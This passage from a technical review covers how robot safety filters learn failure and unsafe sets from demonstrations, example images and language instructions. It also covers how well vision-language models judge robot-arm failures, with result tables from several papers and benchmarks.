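1. The learner starts without a constraint. Because of its entropy bonus, it visits every state with some probability.
2. The expert also has an entropy bonus. It visits every state outside the unsafe set with some probability and never enters the unsafe set.
3. The best classifier for telling the learner's states from the expert's has the output log(ρ_learner(s)/ρ_expert(s)), where ρ is how often each visits state s.
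4. Inside the unsafe set, ρ_expert is zero and the output is infinite. Everywhere else it is finite. The states with infinite output are exactly the unsafe set.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. If the expert visits every safe state, the unsafe set is whatever the expert never visits, regardless of the reward. This is the same "forbid everything unseen" rule that Scobee and Sastry tried to avoid. It works only if the demonstrations cover the whole safe set. Otherwise, the learned constraint also forbids unvisited safe states. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is hard to guarantee in practice and suggest combining many tasks.

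Qadri and colleagues simulated two versions of a car that had to avoid a disc of radius 1 while disturbances pushed it around. The agile version could reverse at 0.9, slightly faster than the strongest disturbance of about 0.85. The other could reverse at only 0.1 and turned less than half as fast, so its unsafe set was larger. Qadri and colleagues computed both unsafe sets on a grid and ran Kim and colleagues' method on demonstrations for about 200 start-goal pairs.

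The learned constraint resembled the true unsafe set for both cars and was larger for the less agile one, as the theory predicts. Qadri and colleagues attribute the errors to gaps in the demonstrations. They also report accuracy, precision and recall over three training runs, but the chart's caption names the failure set, not the unsafe set, as the reference, so it is unclear what these scores measure. The evidence comes from one simple system with three state variables.

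The result also explains why earlier experiments seemed to recover the failure set. Qadri and colleagues note that researchers often use agile robots, which can stop or turn away at the last moment. For these robots, the unsafe set and the failure set are almost the same. This is probably why the constraint x < −3 transferred so well between robots in Anwar and colleagues' tests.

### Transfer to a different robot

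A failure set such as "candy on the table" is the same for every robot arm, but an unsafe set, which contains the states from which failure is unavoidable, depends on the arm's dynamics. Treating the unsafe set as the failure set matters little for the same robot, because any state from which that robot cannot avoid entering the unsafe set is already in it. It causes problems when the constraint is transferred to a robot with different dynamics.

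The car in the earlier example must avoid a disc with a radius of 0.5 metres and, when heading straight for the centre, has to start turning 1.02 metres from it. A car that turns twice as fast at the same speed has a turning radius of 0.4 metres and can wait until it is √(0.9² − 0.4²) ≈ 0.81 metres from the centre.

If the demonstrations come from the slow car, the learned constraint is too strict for the nimble one. It forbids heading for the centre from within 1.02 metres, although the nimble car could still turn away at 0.9 metres. With several obstacles, the constraint may leave no permitted route.

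In the opposite direction, the outcome depends on how an engineer uses the learned set. If the engineer treats the nimble car's constraint as a finished unsafe set, the slow car counts as safe at 0.9 metres, even though it can no longer avoid the disc from there. If the engineer instead treats the constraint as a failure set and computes V with the slow car's dynamics, the result is correct. From any state outside its own unsafe set, the slow car can stay outside that set for ever. That set contains the nimble car's unsafe set, so the slow car avoids both.

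Qadri and colleagues instead expect over-caution when a constraint is transferred from a moderately agile robot to a less agile one. But they also assume that the less agile robot's unsafe set contains the more agile robot's, which rules out extra caution by the argument above. Over-caution is possible when neither set contains the other, for instance if one car brakes better and the other turns better.

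Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from robots with different dynamics and keeping only the states that all the learned constraints forbid. They have not tested this. For our two cars, the overlap is the nimble car's unsafe set, which still extends to 0.81 metres. The overlap equals the failure set only if, from each state that has not yet failed, at least one of the robots could still avoid failure.

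They also suggest learning the constraint from features that do not depend on the dynamics. For the car, position without heading would probably work. Every position outside the disc lies on some safe drive, so if the demonstrations covered all of those positions, only the disc would remain forbidden. The corresponding features for a bag of candy are much less clear.

The learned constraint can also reflect the limits of the controls the expert used. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) studies experts whose interface forces them into slow, segmented movements. An ICL method could easily infer that the expert considers a movement dangerous when the interface does not allow it.

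### Newer methods, including some that use images

Yang and Sibai (2025) use the result in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*. Training a barrier function requires examples of both recoverable and unrecoverable states, and a constraint that approximates the unsafe set can label them. They start with a reference controller that performs the task but ignores safety. They train a network to output −1 on the expert's states and +1 on states visited by a filtered version of the controller. The network then labels new trajectories, and a barrier function trained on them becomes the next filter.

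In four simulated tasks, including a car and a quadrotor, this method worked better than two earlier ways of learning barrier functions from demonstrations, and about as well as a barrier function trained on true labels. However, Yang and Sibai generated the demonstrations by applying a hand-designed barrier function to the same reference controller, so every deviation from that controller was for safety. They note that if an expert deviates for other reasons, the learned constraint becomes too conservative. They also set the threshold between safe and unsafe separately for each task, between 0.3 and 0.6.

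Another group of methods uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, equations that hold at any locally optimal solution of a constrained problem. Roughly, if a small change would improve the demonstrator's path, some constraint must be blocking that change. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026) applies this idea to videos. The method tracks keypoints on the objects, learns how they move in response to the robot's actions, and searches for a constraint under which the demonstrations are approximately optimal. Because it learns the dynamics, it can handle soft objects whose motion has no known formula. For the candy bag, it might learn not to tilt the bag too far, but it can't track spilled candy because the safe videos don't show any.

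Choosing which demonstrations to request can also reduce the ambiguity. The algorithm in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) chooses start and goal states for which a demonstration would be most informative. In our grid, we could ask for a route from A3 to C3. If the demonstrator goes straight through B3, that cell is safe.

Two recent papers also learn constraints from safe data alone. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) learns collision constraints for a quadcopter and a swimming robot. *ILCL* (2025) learns constraints written in temporal logic, so they can depend on the order of events, and tests them in new, randomly generated environments.

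### Demonstrations compared with frame labels

| | Labelled frames | Safe demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Human work | About seven seconds per trajectory for the candy bag, after recording | Skilled operation in many different tasks |
| Failures in the recordings | Needed | Not needed |
| Other requirements | None for the labels | Usually the task's reward or a reference controller, and a simulator or model of the dynamics |
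| What the method learns | The failure set | At best, the unsafe set of the demonstrator's robot |
| States missing from the recordings | Unpredictable output | Often forbidden, even if safe |

Demonstrations are attractive mainly because nobody has to cause a failure. Methods that train a policy lose part of this advantage, because the policy has to try the higher-reward actions that the expert avoided. This does no harm in a simulator. But the candy bag has no good simulator, so the policy would have to practise on the real arm and spill candy, or practise in a world model, which itself needs recordings of spills.

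Unmarked mistakes in demonstrations make the inference harder. Scobee and Sastry's method requires every demonstration to respect the constraint, so if one person out of a hundred carelessly walks through B1, the method can no longer forbid B1. Kim and colleagues added random noise to their experts' actions and still learned policies that were as safe as the experts and earned more reward, but they did not recover the exact constraint. Their guarantee is also relative to the expert, so the learned policy may be careless if the expert is.

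Failed demonstrations become useful once someone has marked them as failures. Suppose a run in our grid goes through A2, A3, B3 and B2 and fails somewhere on the way. The safe demonstration has already shown that A2 and B2 are safe, so the failure must be in A3 or B3. To decide between them, someone has to mark the frame in which the failure happens. Labelling a small part of the data can also help. Yang and Sibai describe a method by Farrel and colleagues that learns a barrier function from partly labelled data, using detectors for unusual states to classify the rest.

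## Can an example image or a sentence define the failure set?

Labelled frames and demonstrations fix the failure set before anyone computes a safety value. If the robot's owner later wants the candy kept away from a laptop too, somebody has to label new frames, train a new classifier and compute V again. Researchers have tried three methods in which the user specifies the failure while the robot is running. The first uses an example picture, the second turns a sentence into a region on the robot's map, and the third feeds the sentence into the network that learns the safety value.

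In all of them, engineers still decide beforehand how to measure closeness to failure. The image or sentence then selects one failure set from a family the engineers have prepared.

### One picture of what must not happen

Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, ask the user for a picture of the unwanted outcome, such as chocolates lying in a certain part of a table. The encoder turns this picture into a latent state z_c. The margin compares it with the current latent state z:

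ℓ(z; z_c) = −sim(P(z), P(z_c)).

P is a small network, the projector, that maps a latent state to a shorter vector. The cosine similarity, sim, is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A state that matches the picture therefore has a margin of −1. States with a margin of at most δ count as failures, so if δ = −0.8, the failures are the states with a similarity of 0.8 or more. Subtracting δ from ℓ moves the boundary back to zero.

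The projector is necessary because a raw latent state mixes everything that helps to predict the camera picture. Agrawal and colleagues trained it on pairs of recorded images with known positions. Their simulation again uses a car that must avoid a disc. For two images with the car a distance d apart, in metres, the similarity should be

s = max{1 − d²/√2, −1},

and training minimises (sim − s)². Two images of the car at the same spot should score 1 whatever its heading, and two images half a metre apart should score 0.82. These labels are more demanding than yes-or-no labels, since each pair needs a number. In return, one set of labels serves for a disc anywhere on the floor.

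The projector also determines which aspect of the picture matters. A picture of the car at the centre, facing north, forbids the whole disc around the centre, whatever the car's heading. In the tabletop task, the labels described where the objects lay, so a picture of candy next to its bag would forbid objects in that place but not spilling.

The safety value V(z; z_c) takes both latent states as inputs. For each imagined run, the training program draws one recorded frame as the starting point and another as the constraint, then applies the usual discounted Bellman equation. After training, the user can therefore specify the constraint with any recorded image.

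### Choosing the size of the failure set after training

Agrawal and colleagues prove that δ can wait until V is finished. Suppose V solves the discounted equation for ℓ. Replacing ℓ with ℓ − δ and V with V − δ turns the right-hand side into

(1 − γ)(ℓ − δ) + γ(min{ℓ, max over a of V(next state)} − δ),

which is the old right-hand side minus δ. So V − δ solves the new equation, and because the solution is unique, it is the safety value for the new margin. A filter can simply compare V with δ. Shifting a margin is harmless even under a discount, whereas rescaling only its positive part was not.

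The result assumes an exact V, and it does not remove the distortion from discounting. If δ is −0.82, the shifted margin runs from −0.18 at the forbidden spot to 1.82 far away, so its magnitude is much smaller at the failure than at the safest states. In the worst case, where the margin drops from 1.82 to −0.18 in one step, γ = 0.99 gives at most 9 steps of warning. Agrawal and colleagues raised γ to 0.9999 during training, which gives more than 900 steps.

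They tested the car with 50 constraint images and compared each learned V with one computed on a grid. They also ran the safety policy from 250 states from which the car could still avoid failure. The reported rates are consistent only if "safe" is the positive class, so the false-positive rate is the share of unsafe states that the filter accepted.

| Filter | Unsafe states classed as safe | Runs kept safe |
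|---|---|---|
| True state, disc anywhere | 5.0% | 98.8% |
| Images, yes-or-no classifier, one fixed disc | 4.1% | 90.8% |
| Images, similarity margin, one fixed disc | 8.0% | 90.4% |
| AnySafe, disc anywhere | 8.2% | 92.4% |
| AnySafe without the projector | 48.0% | 83.6% |

Allowing the filter to accept any picture added almost no error compared with a similarity margin for one disc. Using a similarity margin had a larger effect, roughly doubling the classifier's dangerous error. Without the projector, the filter accepted nearly half of all unsafe states.

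The projector's output cannot fully replace the latent state, because it omits the car's heading and the unsafe set depends on heading. When V received only projected vectors, the share of safe runs fell to 50.4%.

In another test, Agrawal and colleagues used one V with three thresholds, calibrated on labelled pairs for discs with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres. The car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres respectively.

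AnySafe tested its filter on a real robot arm that swept small objects across a table with a brush. It trained the projector on 300 labelled trajectories, then replayed 30 sweeps towards the forbidden regions with the filter switched on. The objects were inside those regions in apparently fewer than 2% of the recorded states. Three ordinary latent safety filters, each trained for one region, did worse on arbitrary pictures. When a picture showed objects between two of these regions, AnySafe detected the danger, but none of the fixed filters did.

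Agrawal and colleagues assume that the user's picture resembles something in the world model's recordings. They also list the dense labels as a limitation. For spilled candy, someone would first have to rate the similarity of two spills from −1 to 1.

### A sentence turned into a region on the floor

A wheeled robot on a flat floor has few state variables and well-known dynamics, so a computer can recalculate its safety value within seconds. Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, use this to add constraints during a drive:

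1. The user gives an instruction such as "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape."
2. OWLv2, an object detector that accepts free-form descriptions, draws boxes around the matching parts of the camera image.
3. The program uses depth readings to project the boxes onto the floor and adds them to the failure set, which initially contains only the obstacles on the robot's map.
4. The program recomputes V, starting from the previous V instead of from the margin.

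The last step saves time because a new forbidden patch usually changes V in only part of the state space. It also suits a failure set that only grows, because the old V is then at least as high as the new one in every state, and the recursion lowers it step by step, as it did from V = ℓ in the five-state candy example. Withdrawing an instruction would be harder, because some old values would then be too low and the undiscounted recursion could fail to raise them.

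The wording affected the size of the failure set. In a simulated living room with an exercise corner, "floor mat and weights" produced a failure set 0.83 times as large as the true one. With "exercise station", the detector marked most of the room, and the failure set was 4.04 times as large as the true one. For a rug in a hallway, different descriptions produced failure sets close to the true size.

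Santos and colleagues also ran a planner that had information about the same regions but no safety filter. With this planner, the robot collided in the living room and drove over the rug in the hallway. With the filter, the robot avoided both failures, though the safety policy controlled it for 24% of the drive in the living room and 62% in the hallway. Each result comes from one scene with a fixed start and goal.

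Instructions can also come too late. Recomputing V took about 3 seconds in the living room. The filter kept the robot off the mat when the instruction arrived after 6 or 9 seconds, but not after 12, when the robot was already too close. The robot could then only leave the forbidden area as quickly as possible. In a test on a real robot, the filter kept it out of an area marked with caution tape. The drive took 26 seconds, compared with 18 for a planner that went through the area.

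### Speed limits and vague instructions

Not every instruction describes a no-go area. Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, have the language model GPT-4o fill in a form with five fields: the type of constraint, the object, a buffer distance, a maximum speed and a maximum turning rate. Two segmentation models locate the object in the camera image, and depth readings place it on the map. The form then determines the margin:

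| Type of constraint | Margin |
|---|---|
| Keep out of a place | Distance to the object, minus the buffer |
| Move slowly | The smaller of two numbers: speed limit minus speed, and turning limit minus turning rate |
| Vague intent, such as "be quiet around the bed" | The larger of the two margins above |

The maximum acts as an "or" here, so the robot can be near the bed if it moves slowly, and it can move at any speed when it is far away. When several instructions apply, the program takes the minimum of their margins, which acts as an "and".

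The formula as printed subtracts the buffer from the whole expression. With a buffer of 1 metre and a speed limit of 0.3 metres per second, a robot standing still half a metre from the bed would then have a margin of at most 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and count as a failure. Feng and colleagues presumably subtract the buffer from the distance alone.

Feng and colleagues do not compute a value function in advance, because speed limits and regions can change at any time. At every step, the program samples 50 control sequences, improves on the best one, simulates a short future and takes the highest minimum margin it finds. This follows the definition of V, but with a short horizon and a limited search. They acknowledge that it gives no formal guarantee. The short horizon works because a wheeled robot can brake within a few steps. It would work less well for the yanked bag of candy, where braking may not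 prevent the failure.

They tested the system in simulation, with perfect sensors and five runs per instruction. A run succeeded if the robot reached the goal and broke no constraint.

| Kind of instruction | Runs | Respected the instruction | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not go beneath something | 25 | 100% | 92% |
| Keep a distance | 10 | 100% | 80% |
| Move slowly | 30 | 93% | 90% |
| Combinations | 15 | 93% | 73% |
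| Vague intent | 10 | 100% | 60% |

The main problem with vague instructions was that the robot sometimes failed to reach its goal. All the unsuccessful runs in the last row timed out, half because the perceived forbidden region was too large and half because the filter kept overriding the planner. The 100% in that row is also hard to interpret, because there is no independent standard for what an instruction such as "be extra careful near stairs" requires.

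More accurate outlines helped the robot follow instructions to stay out of an area. Feng and colleagues combined their own filter with the box-based perception of Santos and colleagues, then compared this with their own system, which uses segmentation models. With boxes, the robot respected the instruction in 70% of runs and timed out in 45% because the region was too large. With segmentation models, the figures were 100% and 5%.

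*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a related approach to robot arms. A language model uses a map of the objects in the scene to infer which spatial relationships, behaviours and poses would be unsafe. The user does not have to state each constraint, but the language model then determines the failure set.

### A sentence fed into the safety value

Tabbara and colleagues train one safety value that takes the instruction as an input, rather than translating the instruction into a region. They apply this to simulated robot arms. Many such arms now run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera pictures and an instruction directly into movements. Tabbara and colleagues found that adding a constraint such as "avoid the wine bottle" to the instruction can have little effect on the movements.

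They use one of these models, π0.5, as an encoder. Its vision-language part jointly processes images from two cameras, the safety sentence and the arm's position readings. The latent state z is the average of the 968 output vectors, each containing 2,048 numbers. Because z depends on the sentence, the same scene can have different safety values under different instructions. A single critic, the network that learns Q(z, a), covers all the constraints in a task. It learns from simulator runs, without a world model.

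If the critic's score for the task controller's action is too low, the filter samples other actions and chooses the closest one with an acceptable score. There were three tasks:

- In Safe Grab, the arm moves a block to a goal while avoiding one or two of three objects: a milk box, a wine bottle and a black book.
- In Safe Wipe, it wipes a dirty patch while avoiding objects from the same set.
- In Stack Blocks, it builds a stack of three or four blocks, and each sentence names the colour of the block to grasp next.

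The margin in all three tasks came from distances in the simulator, not from language. For "avoid the milk box", it was the distance between the arm and the milk box minus a threshold of 0.02. For "grasp the red cube", it was a small tolerance minus the distance from the gripper to the red cube. The critic therefore learned which known distance belongs to which sentence. A sentence such as "do not spill the candy" would first need its own margin. Tabbara and colleagues considered using vision-language models for this, but judged them too unreliable.

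The Stack Blocks constraint is effectively a goal, because its failure set contains every position that is not close to the correct cube. The arm therefore begins each stage in failure. Under the avoid-only equation, the exact value is the same whether the arm moves towards the cube or stays put, because the present margin is the lowest along either path. The filter still guided the arm to the correct cube in most runs. Random actions during training may have helped, because an arm that has moved closer can make a stray movement without its margin falling below where it started. A reach-avoid value would express the task more directly.

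### What the shared filter achieved

The table compares results on 50 scenes per task. "Separate filters" means one filter for each object or block. The last column shows a shared filter that received exact object positions and a code for the constraint instead of pictures and a sentence.

| Task and measure | No filter | Shared filter | Separate filters | Shared, exact positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
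| Safe Grab, runs with a collision | 76% | 46% | 56% | 46% |
| Safe Grab, block delivered | 100% | 40% | 54% | 60% |
| Safe Wipe, runs with a collision | 84% | 72% | 58% | 48% |
| Safe Wipe, dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 6% | 9% |
| Three blocks, correct order | 0% | 80% | 74% | 82% |
| Three blocks, stack completed | 0% | 52% | 34% | 48% |
| Four blocks, correct order | 0% | 64% | 50% | 94% |
| Four blocks, stack completed | 0% | 0% | 2% | 14% |

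The zeros without a filter are by design, because the task controller always reached for the nearest block and the experimenters never placed the correct block nearest.

A collision rate of 46% is still far too high for a safety filter. In Safe Grab, exact positions did not lower the rate, so the difficulty of reading the scene and the sentence cannot fully explain it. Even a filter with perfect information failed to keep the entire arm clear of obstacles. In Safe Wipe, exact positions helped considerably, but all the filters prevented most of the wiping.

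A filter could reduce collisions by avoiding everything, regardless of the sentence. To test for this, Tabbara and colleagues placed two objects in each scene and named only one of them. They made the task controller head for the named object in one run and the unnamed object in another.

| Task and objects | Touched the named object | Touched the unnamed object |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Grab, familiar objects | 26% | 74% |
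| Safe Grab, unseen objects | 52% | 60% |
| Safe Wipe, familiar objects | 38% | 56% |
| Safe Wipe, unseen objects | 56% | 70% |

With objects from the training data, the filter clearly responded to the sentence, especially in Safe Grab, where the difference was 48 percentage points. With a moka pot, a yellow book and a white box, which were not in the training data, that difference fell to 8 points. If these rates also come from 50 scenes, the smaller difference could easily be chance.

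New colours caused less trouble in the three-block task. The arm followed the correct order in 82% of runs, about as often as with familiar colours. With four blocks, the rate fell from 64% for familiar colours to 44% for new ones. In another test, a cylinder and a cube had the same colour, so only the shape named in the sentence could identify the target. The arm was correct in 62% of runs, which Tabbara and colleagues take as evidence that the filter uses shape. The evidence is weak because the arm had only two blocks to choose from, so a random first choice would be correct half the time.

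Averaging the 968 vectors may discard spatial detail. In Safe Grab, a learned weighting raised contact with the unnamed object to 84% and left contact with the named one at 26%. But in Safe Wipe it brought the two rates to 68% and 64%, so the filter barely distinguished between the objects. Storing all the vectors would increase the memory needed for training data from 0.8 to about 740 gigabytes.

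The filter is also currently too slow for a real arm. Choosing an action took about 220 milliseconds, but the controller needed one every 50 milliseconds. Using the safety policy's action directly took 43 milliseconds but lowered the share of completed three-block stacks from 52% to 33%.

### What a sentence leaves open

A sentence may refer to an object that is not there. In one test, Tabbara and colleagues told the filter which colour of "cube" to grasp when the only objects were cylinders. The arm still followed the intended colour order in 64% of runs. This may be what the user wants if they chose the wrong word for the cylinder, but if they meant a cube that someone has since removed, the robot should probably stop and ask.

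With the method of Santos and colleagues, by contrast, the program adds nothing to the failure set if the object is absent and the detector finds no match. The program also adds nothing if the object is present but the detector misses it, and every state in the forbidden area then becomes a missed failure.

Instructions also rarely contain numbers, though every margin needs a boundary. "Stay away from the chairs" does not specify a distance, so GPT-4o has to supply one when it fills in Feng and colleagues' form. The user can inspect and correct that number. The shared critic, however, is trained with a fixed threshold of 0.02. If a user asked it to stay 10 centimetres away from the bottle, nothing in its training would make it behave differently, because the distance never varied in its training sentences. AnySafe takes its boundary from pairs of images, whose labels reflect how close the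 labeller considered too close.

Even the kind of event that counts as a failure can be unclear. When Tabbara and colleagues tested vision-language models as judges, they counted an object as disturbed if the robot touched, moved, tilted, toppled or spilled it, directly or by pushing something else into it. For the same instruction to avoid an object, their filter used only the object's distance from the arm and anything the arm was holding. Passing very close to a bottle without touching it counts as a failure only under the distance rule. If the arm stays further away but pushes a box into the bottle and knocks it over, that is a failure under the broader definition but not under the distance rule. A toppled bottle remains a failure under the broader definition, while the distance rule treats the scene as safe again once the arm has withdrawn.

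Feng and colleagues instruct the language model to ask the user when an instruction is ambiguous. In 60 attempts with 12 instructions, it filled in the form correctly 52 times and asked for clarification in the other 8. The instruction to ask helps only when the model detects the ambiguity. "Avoid the milk box" would probably not prompt a question, because it sounds clear.

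## How reliable are vision-language models as judges of failure?

The language-conditioned filter of Tabbara and colleagues learned its margin from distances in a simulator, but no such distance exists for a constraint like "do not spill the candy". A vision-language model (VLM) could judge such constraints instead, because it can compare a camera image with a sentence. However, in a 2026 test of eleven models on simulated robot arms, the model that performed best overall recognised only 56% of the failed frames.

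### Frames, clips and finished attempts

A VLM can judge a single frame, a short clip or a finished attempt. Only verdicts on single frames directly define a failure set, because each one gives the sign of ℓ for one state. A verdict on a clip or whole attempt does not specify when the failure happened.

A verdict on a finished attempt covers task success, which is not the same as safety. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), a benchmark for such verdicts, includes 67 failed attempts from a bin-picking dataset. In 61 of them, the robot ran out of time. An arm that never lifts the bag of candy has also failed its task, but it has not entered the failure set. An arm can also enter the failure set by spilling some candy and still put the bag in the right place.

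VLMs can also judge an action before the robot carries it out, and they seem to be better at this than at recognising failures. *HazardArena* (2026) gives the model a picture and a written description of the planned action, such as pushing a metal utensil into a power socket. Qwen2.5-VL-7B stopped 86.7% of the hazardous actions and refused 15.0% of the harmless ones. Given only the text, it stopped all the hazardous actions but refused 30.4% of the harmless ones, so much of the information was in the text. The same model detected only 30.0% of failures in pictures of robot arms.

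### Using the verdicts in the safety computation

The simplest approach uses the VLM itself as the margin function. A program maps the VLM's answer to a negative constant for "failure" and a positive one for "not failure". The resulting margin has only two values, so it cannot rank safe actions, and discounting shortens its warning time.

Labelling every training step with a VLM would be slow but feasible. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, report that their failure-detecting VLM takes 4.3 seconds per answer when it reasons first, and 0.68 seconds in a version without reasoning. Tabbara and colleagues trained their language-conditioned filter on 500,000 simulator steps. Labelling all of them would take almost four days with the faster version, about as long as the training itself, and about 25 days with the slower one. The finished filter would not need the VLM, because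 it uses only the learned Q. If V is learned inside a world model, the imagined states are latent vectors, so a decoder would have to turn them into images before the VLM could label them.

The alternative is to have the VLM label recorded frames once, then train a small classifier on those labels. People can check the labels before training and discard doubtful ones. The classifier may also be less affected by scattered mistakes. But if the VLM regularly misses light touches, the classifier will learn to miss them too.

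### Eleven models on 500 frames

Tabbara and colleagues tested VLMs on 250 failed and 250 safe frames from 5,000 simulated runs. In these runs, the policy π0.5 moved groceries and bowls around a table that also held a black book, a milk carton and a wine bottle. The researchers placed these three objects where the arm was likely to hit them, and 88.6% of the runs contained at least one violation.

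For each frame, the VLM received a single image combining an outside view with a wrist-camera view, a constraint such as "avoid the wine bottle", and a list of what counts as a failure. The correct answers came from the simulator. A frame was a failure if the arm, an object it held, or an object it had pushed was touching the named object, or if the named object had toppled.

The table also includes two further tests, on clips and on pairs of frames.

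| Model | Failed frames detected | Safe frames passed | Clips with a violation detected | Clips without a violation passed | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% | 37.6% | 92.0% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% | 36.0% | 93.1% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.2% | 77.6% | 18.0% | 97.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 94.8% | 6.9% | 100% | 52.6% |
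| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% | 5.8% | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| Cosmos v3 Nano | 9.2% | 98.0% | 1.6% | 97.7% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.0% | 74.8% | 23.3% | 77.0% | 54.4% |
| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 1.6% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Cosmos v2-8b | 1.2% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Cosmos v3 Super | 0% | 100% | 7.9% | 100% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |

Five models labeled nearly every frame safe, which gives about 50% accuracy on a balanced test but is useless for finding failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected the most failures but also labeled 64% of the safe frames as failures. Qwen2.5-VL-7B flagged 30% of the failed frames and 25% of the safe ones, so its flags were almost uninformative.

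Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and GPT-5.5 did best overall, but both missed more than 40% of failures. With 250 failed frames, each detection rate has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the differences in failure detection between these two models and GPT-5.4-mini could be due to chance.

Under the prompt, contact still counted as a failure after the robot had moved away, but the simulator, which supplied the correct answers, labelled such a frame as safe unless the object had toppled. This mismatch may account for a few of the false alarms. It cannot explain the missed failures, because the frames the models missed were failures under the prompt too.

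### Clips, comparisons and scene understanding

Gemini's overall accuracy fell from 75.8% on single frames to 54.7% on short clips. Clips might have helped, because a single frame may not show whether the gripper is touching a bottle or passing in front of it. Tabbara and colleagues cut 276 clips of ten frames each, about one second of video, and labelled a clip as a failure if any of its frames showed a failure.

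That comparison exaggerates the drop. The reported figures imply that 189 of the 276 clips contained a violation, so missed failures lowered accuracy more on the clip test than on the frame test. If clips with and without violations are weighted equally, Gemini's accuracy is 64.8%. This is still lower than on single frames, but the clips may have been harder, since a violation could last for only one of the ten frames.

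In the comparison test, the models were shown two frames and had to choose the safer one. Half of the pairs contained one safe frame and one failure, and the rest contained two safe frames or two failures. When both frames were safe, the one with more distance between the gripper and the named object counted as safer. When both were failures, touching the object counted as less serious than toppling it. GPT-5.5 was right in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Some models nearly always chose the image in the same position, regardless of what it showed.

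Preferences are attractive because they could teach a margin how close each safe state is to failure, which yes-or-no labels cannot do. A common way to learn from them is to train ℓ so that the probability of frame i being safer than frame j is

1 / (1 + e^(−(ℓ(i) − ℓ(j)))).

The formula contains only the difference between the two margins, so adding 5 to ℓ everywhere would leave every probability unchanged but could move the entire failure set above zero. Preferences can therefore rank states, but someone has to label some frames to determine where failure begins.

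In the last test, the models had to identify the object the gripper was holding and the object closest to it. Gemini was correct in 74.2% and 73.0% of cases, respectively, and no other model exceeded 53% on either question. Tabbara and colleagues conclude that basic perception limits these judges. It is probably not the only limit, because GPT-5.5 correctly named the held object in only 46.0% of cases but detected almost as many failures as Gemini.

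### When failures are rare, most alarms are false

Half of the frames in the test were failures, but the share is much smaller in ordinary robot recordings. If it is 2%, 10,000 frames contain 200 failures. At the error rates from the test, Gemini would detect about 113 of these and miss 87. It would also flag 4.8% of the 9,800 safe frames, or about 470, so only 113 of its 583 alarms (about 19%) would be real.

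In general, let p be the share of failures, d the share of failures detected and f the share of safe frames flagged. The share of alarms that are real is then

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

| Share of frames that are failures | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | GPT-5.5 | RoboBrain2.0-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92% | 86% | 57% |
| 10% | 57% | 40% | 13% |
| 2% | 19% | 11% | 3% |
| 0.5% | 6% | 3% | 1% |

A classifier trained on such labels would learn from a "failure" class in which four out of five frames are safe. The hinge loss gives the two classes equal weight, but it cannot correct for this because it does not distinguish wrong labels from correct ones. At a failure rate of 2%, Gemini's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 4.8% to about 1.2% for half of its alarms to be correct.

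The calculation assumes the error rates are the same in ordinary recordings. The safe frames in the test came from scenes designed to cause collisions, so frames with the arm far from any obstacle might produce fewer false alarms. Recording staged failures, as Nakamura and colleagues did for the candy bag, also raises p.

Frequent failures made an imperfect VLM judge more useful in a real-robot experiment by Pacaud and colleagues. The VLM checked each plan and each step, and the robot tried again after an alarm. Under normal conditions, the arm completed 28 of 60 tasks with an untuned VLM and 34 without any checks, a difference that could be chance. When people moved or swapped objects during the task, the same VLM raised the number of completed tasks from 9 to 25 out of 60.

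### FailBench and the judging of finished attempts

FailBench contains 2,197 attempts from 14 public datasets, 12 of them recorded on real robots. Navasardyan and colleagues kept the original datasets' outcome labels and inspected about a quarter of the samples by hand. Three quarters of the failures occurred naturally, and most of the others were staged or constructed from existing recordings.

The evaluation covered 13 detectors: six general VLMs, two trained for robot tasks and five trained specifically to detect failures. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures and the share of successes that a detector recognises. Guessing therefore scores 0.50, even if failures and successes aren't equally common.

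| Detector | Type | Average over the datasets | Staged grasping and placement errors | Contact-rich assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | General | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Guardian | Failure detection | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
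| RoboReward-8B | Failure detection | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Robot tasks | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| ViFailback-8B | Failure detection | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | Robot tasks | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | General | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Failure detection | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | Failure detection | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

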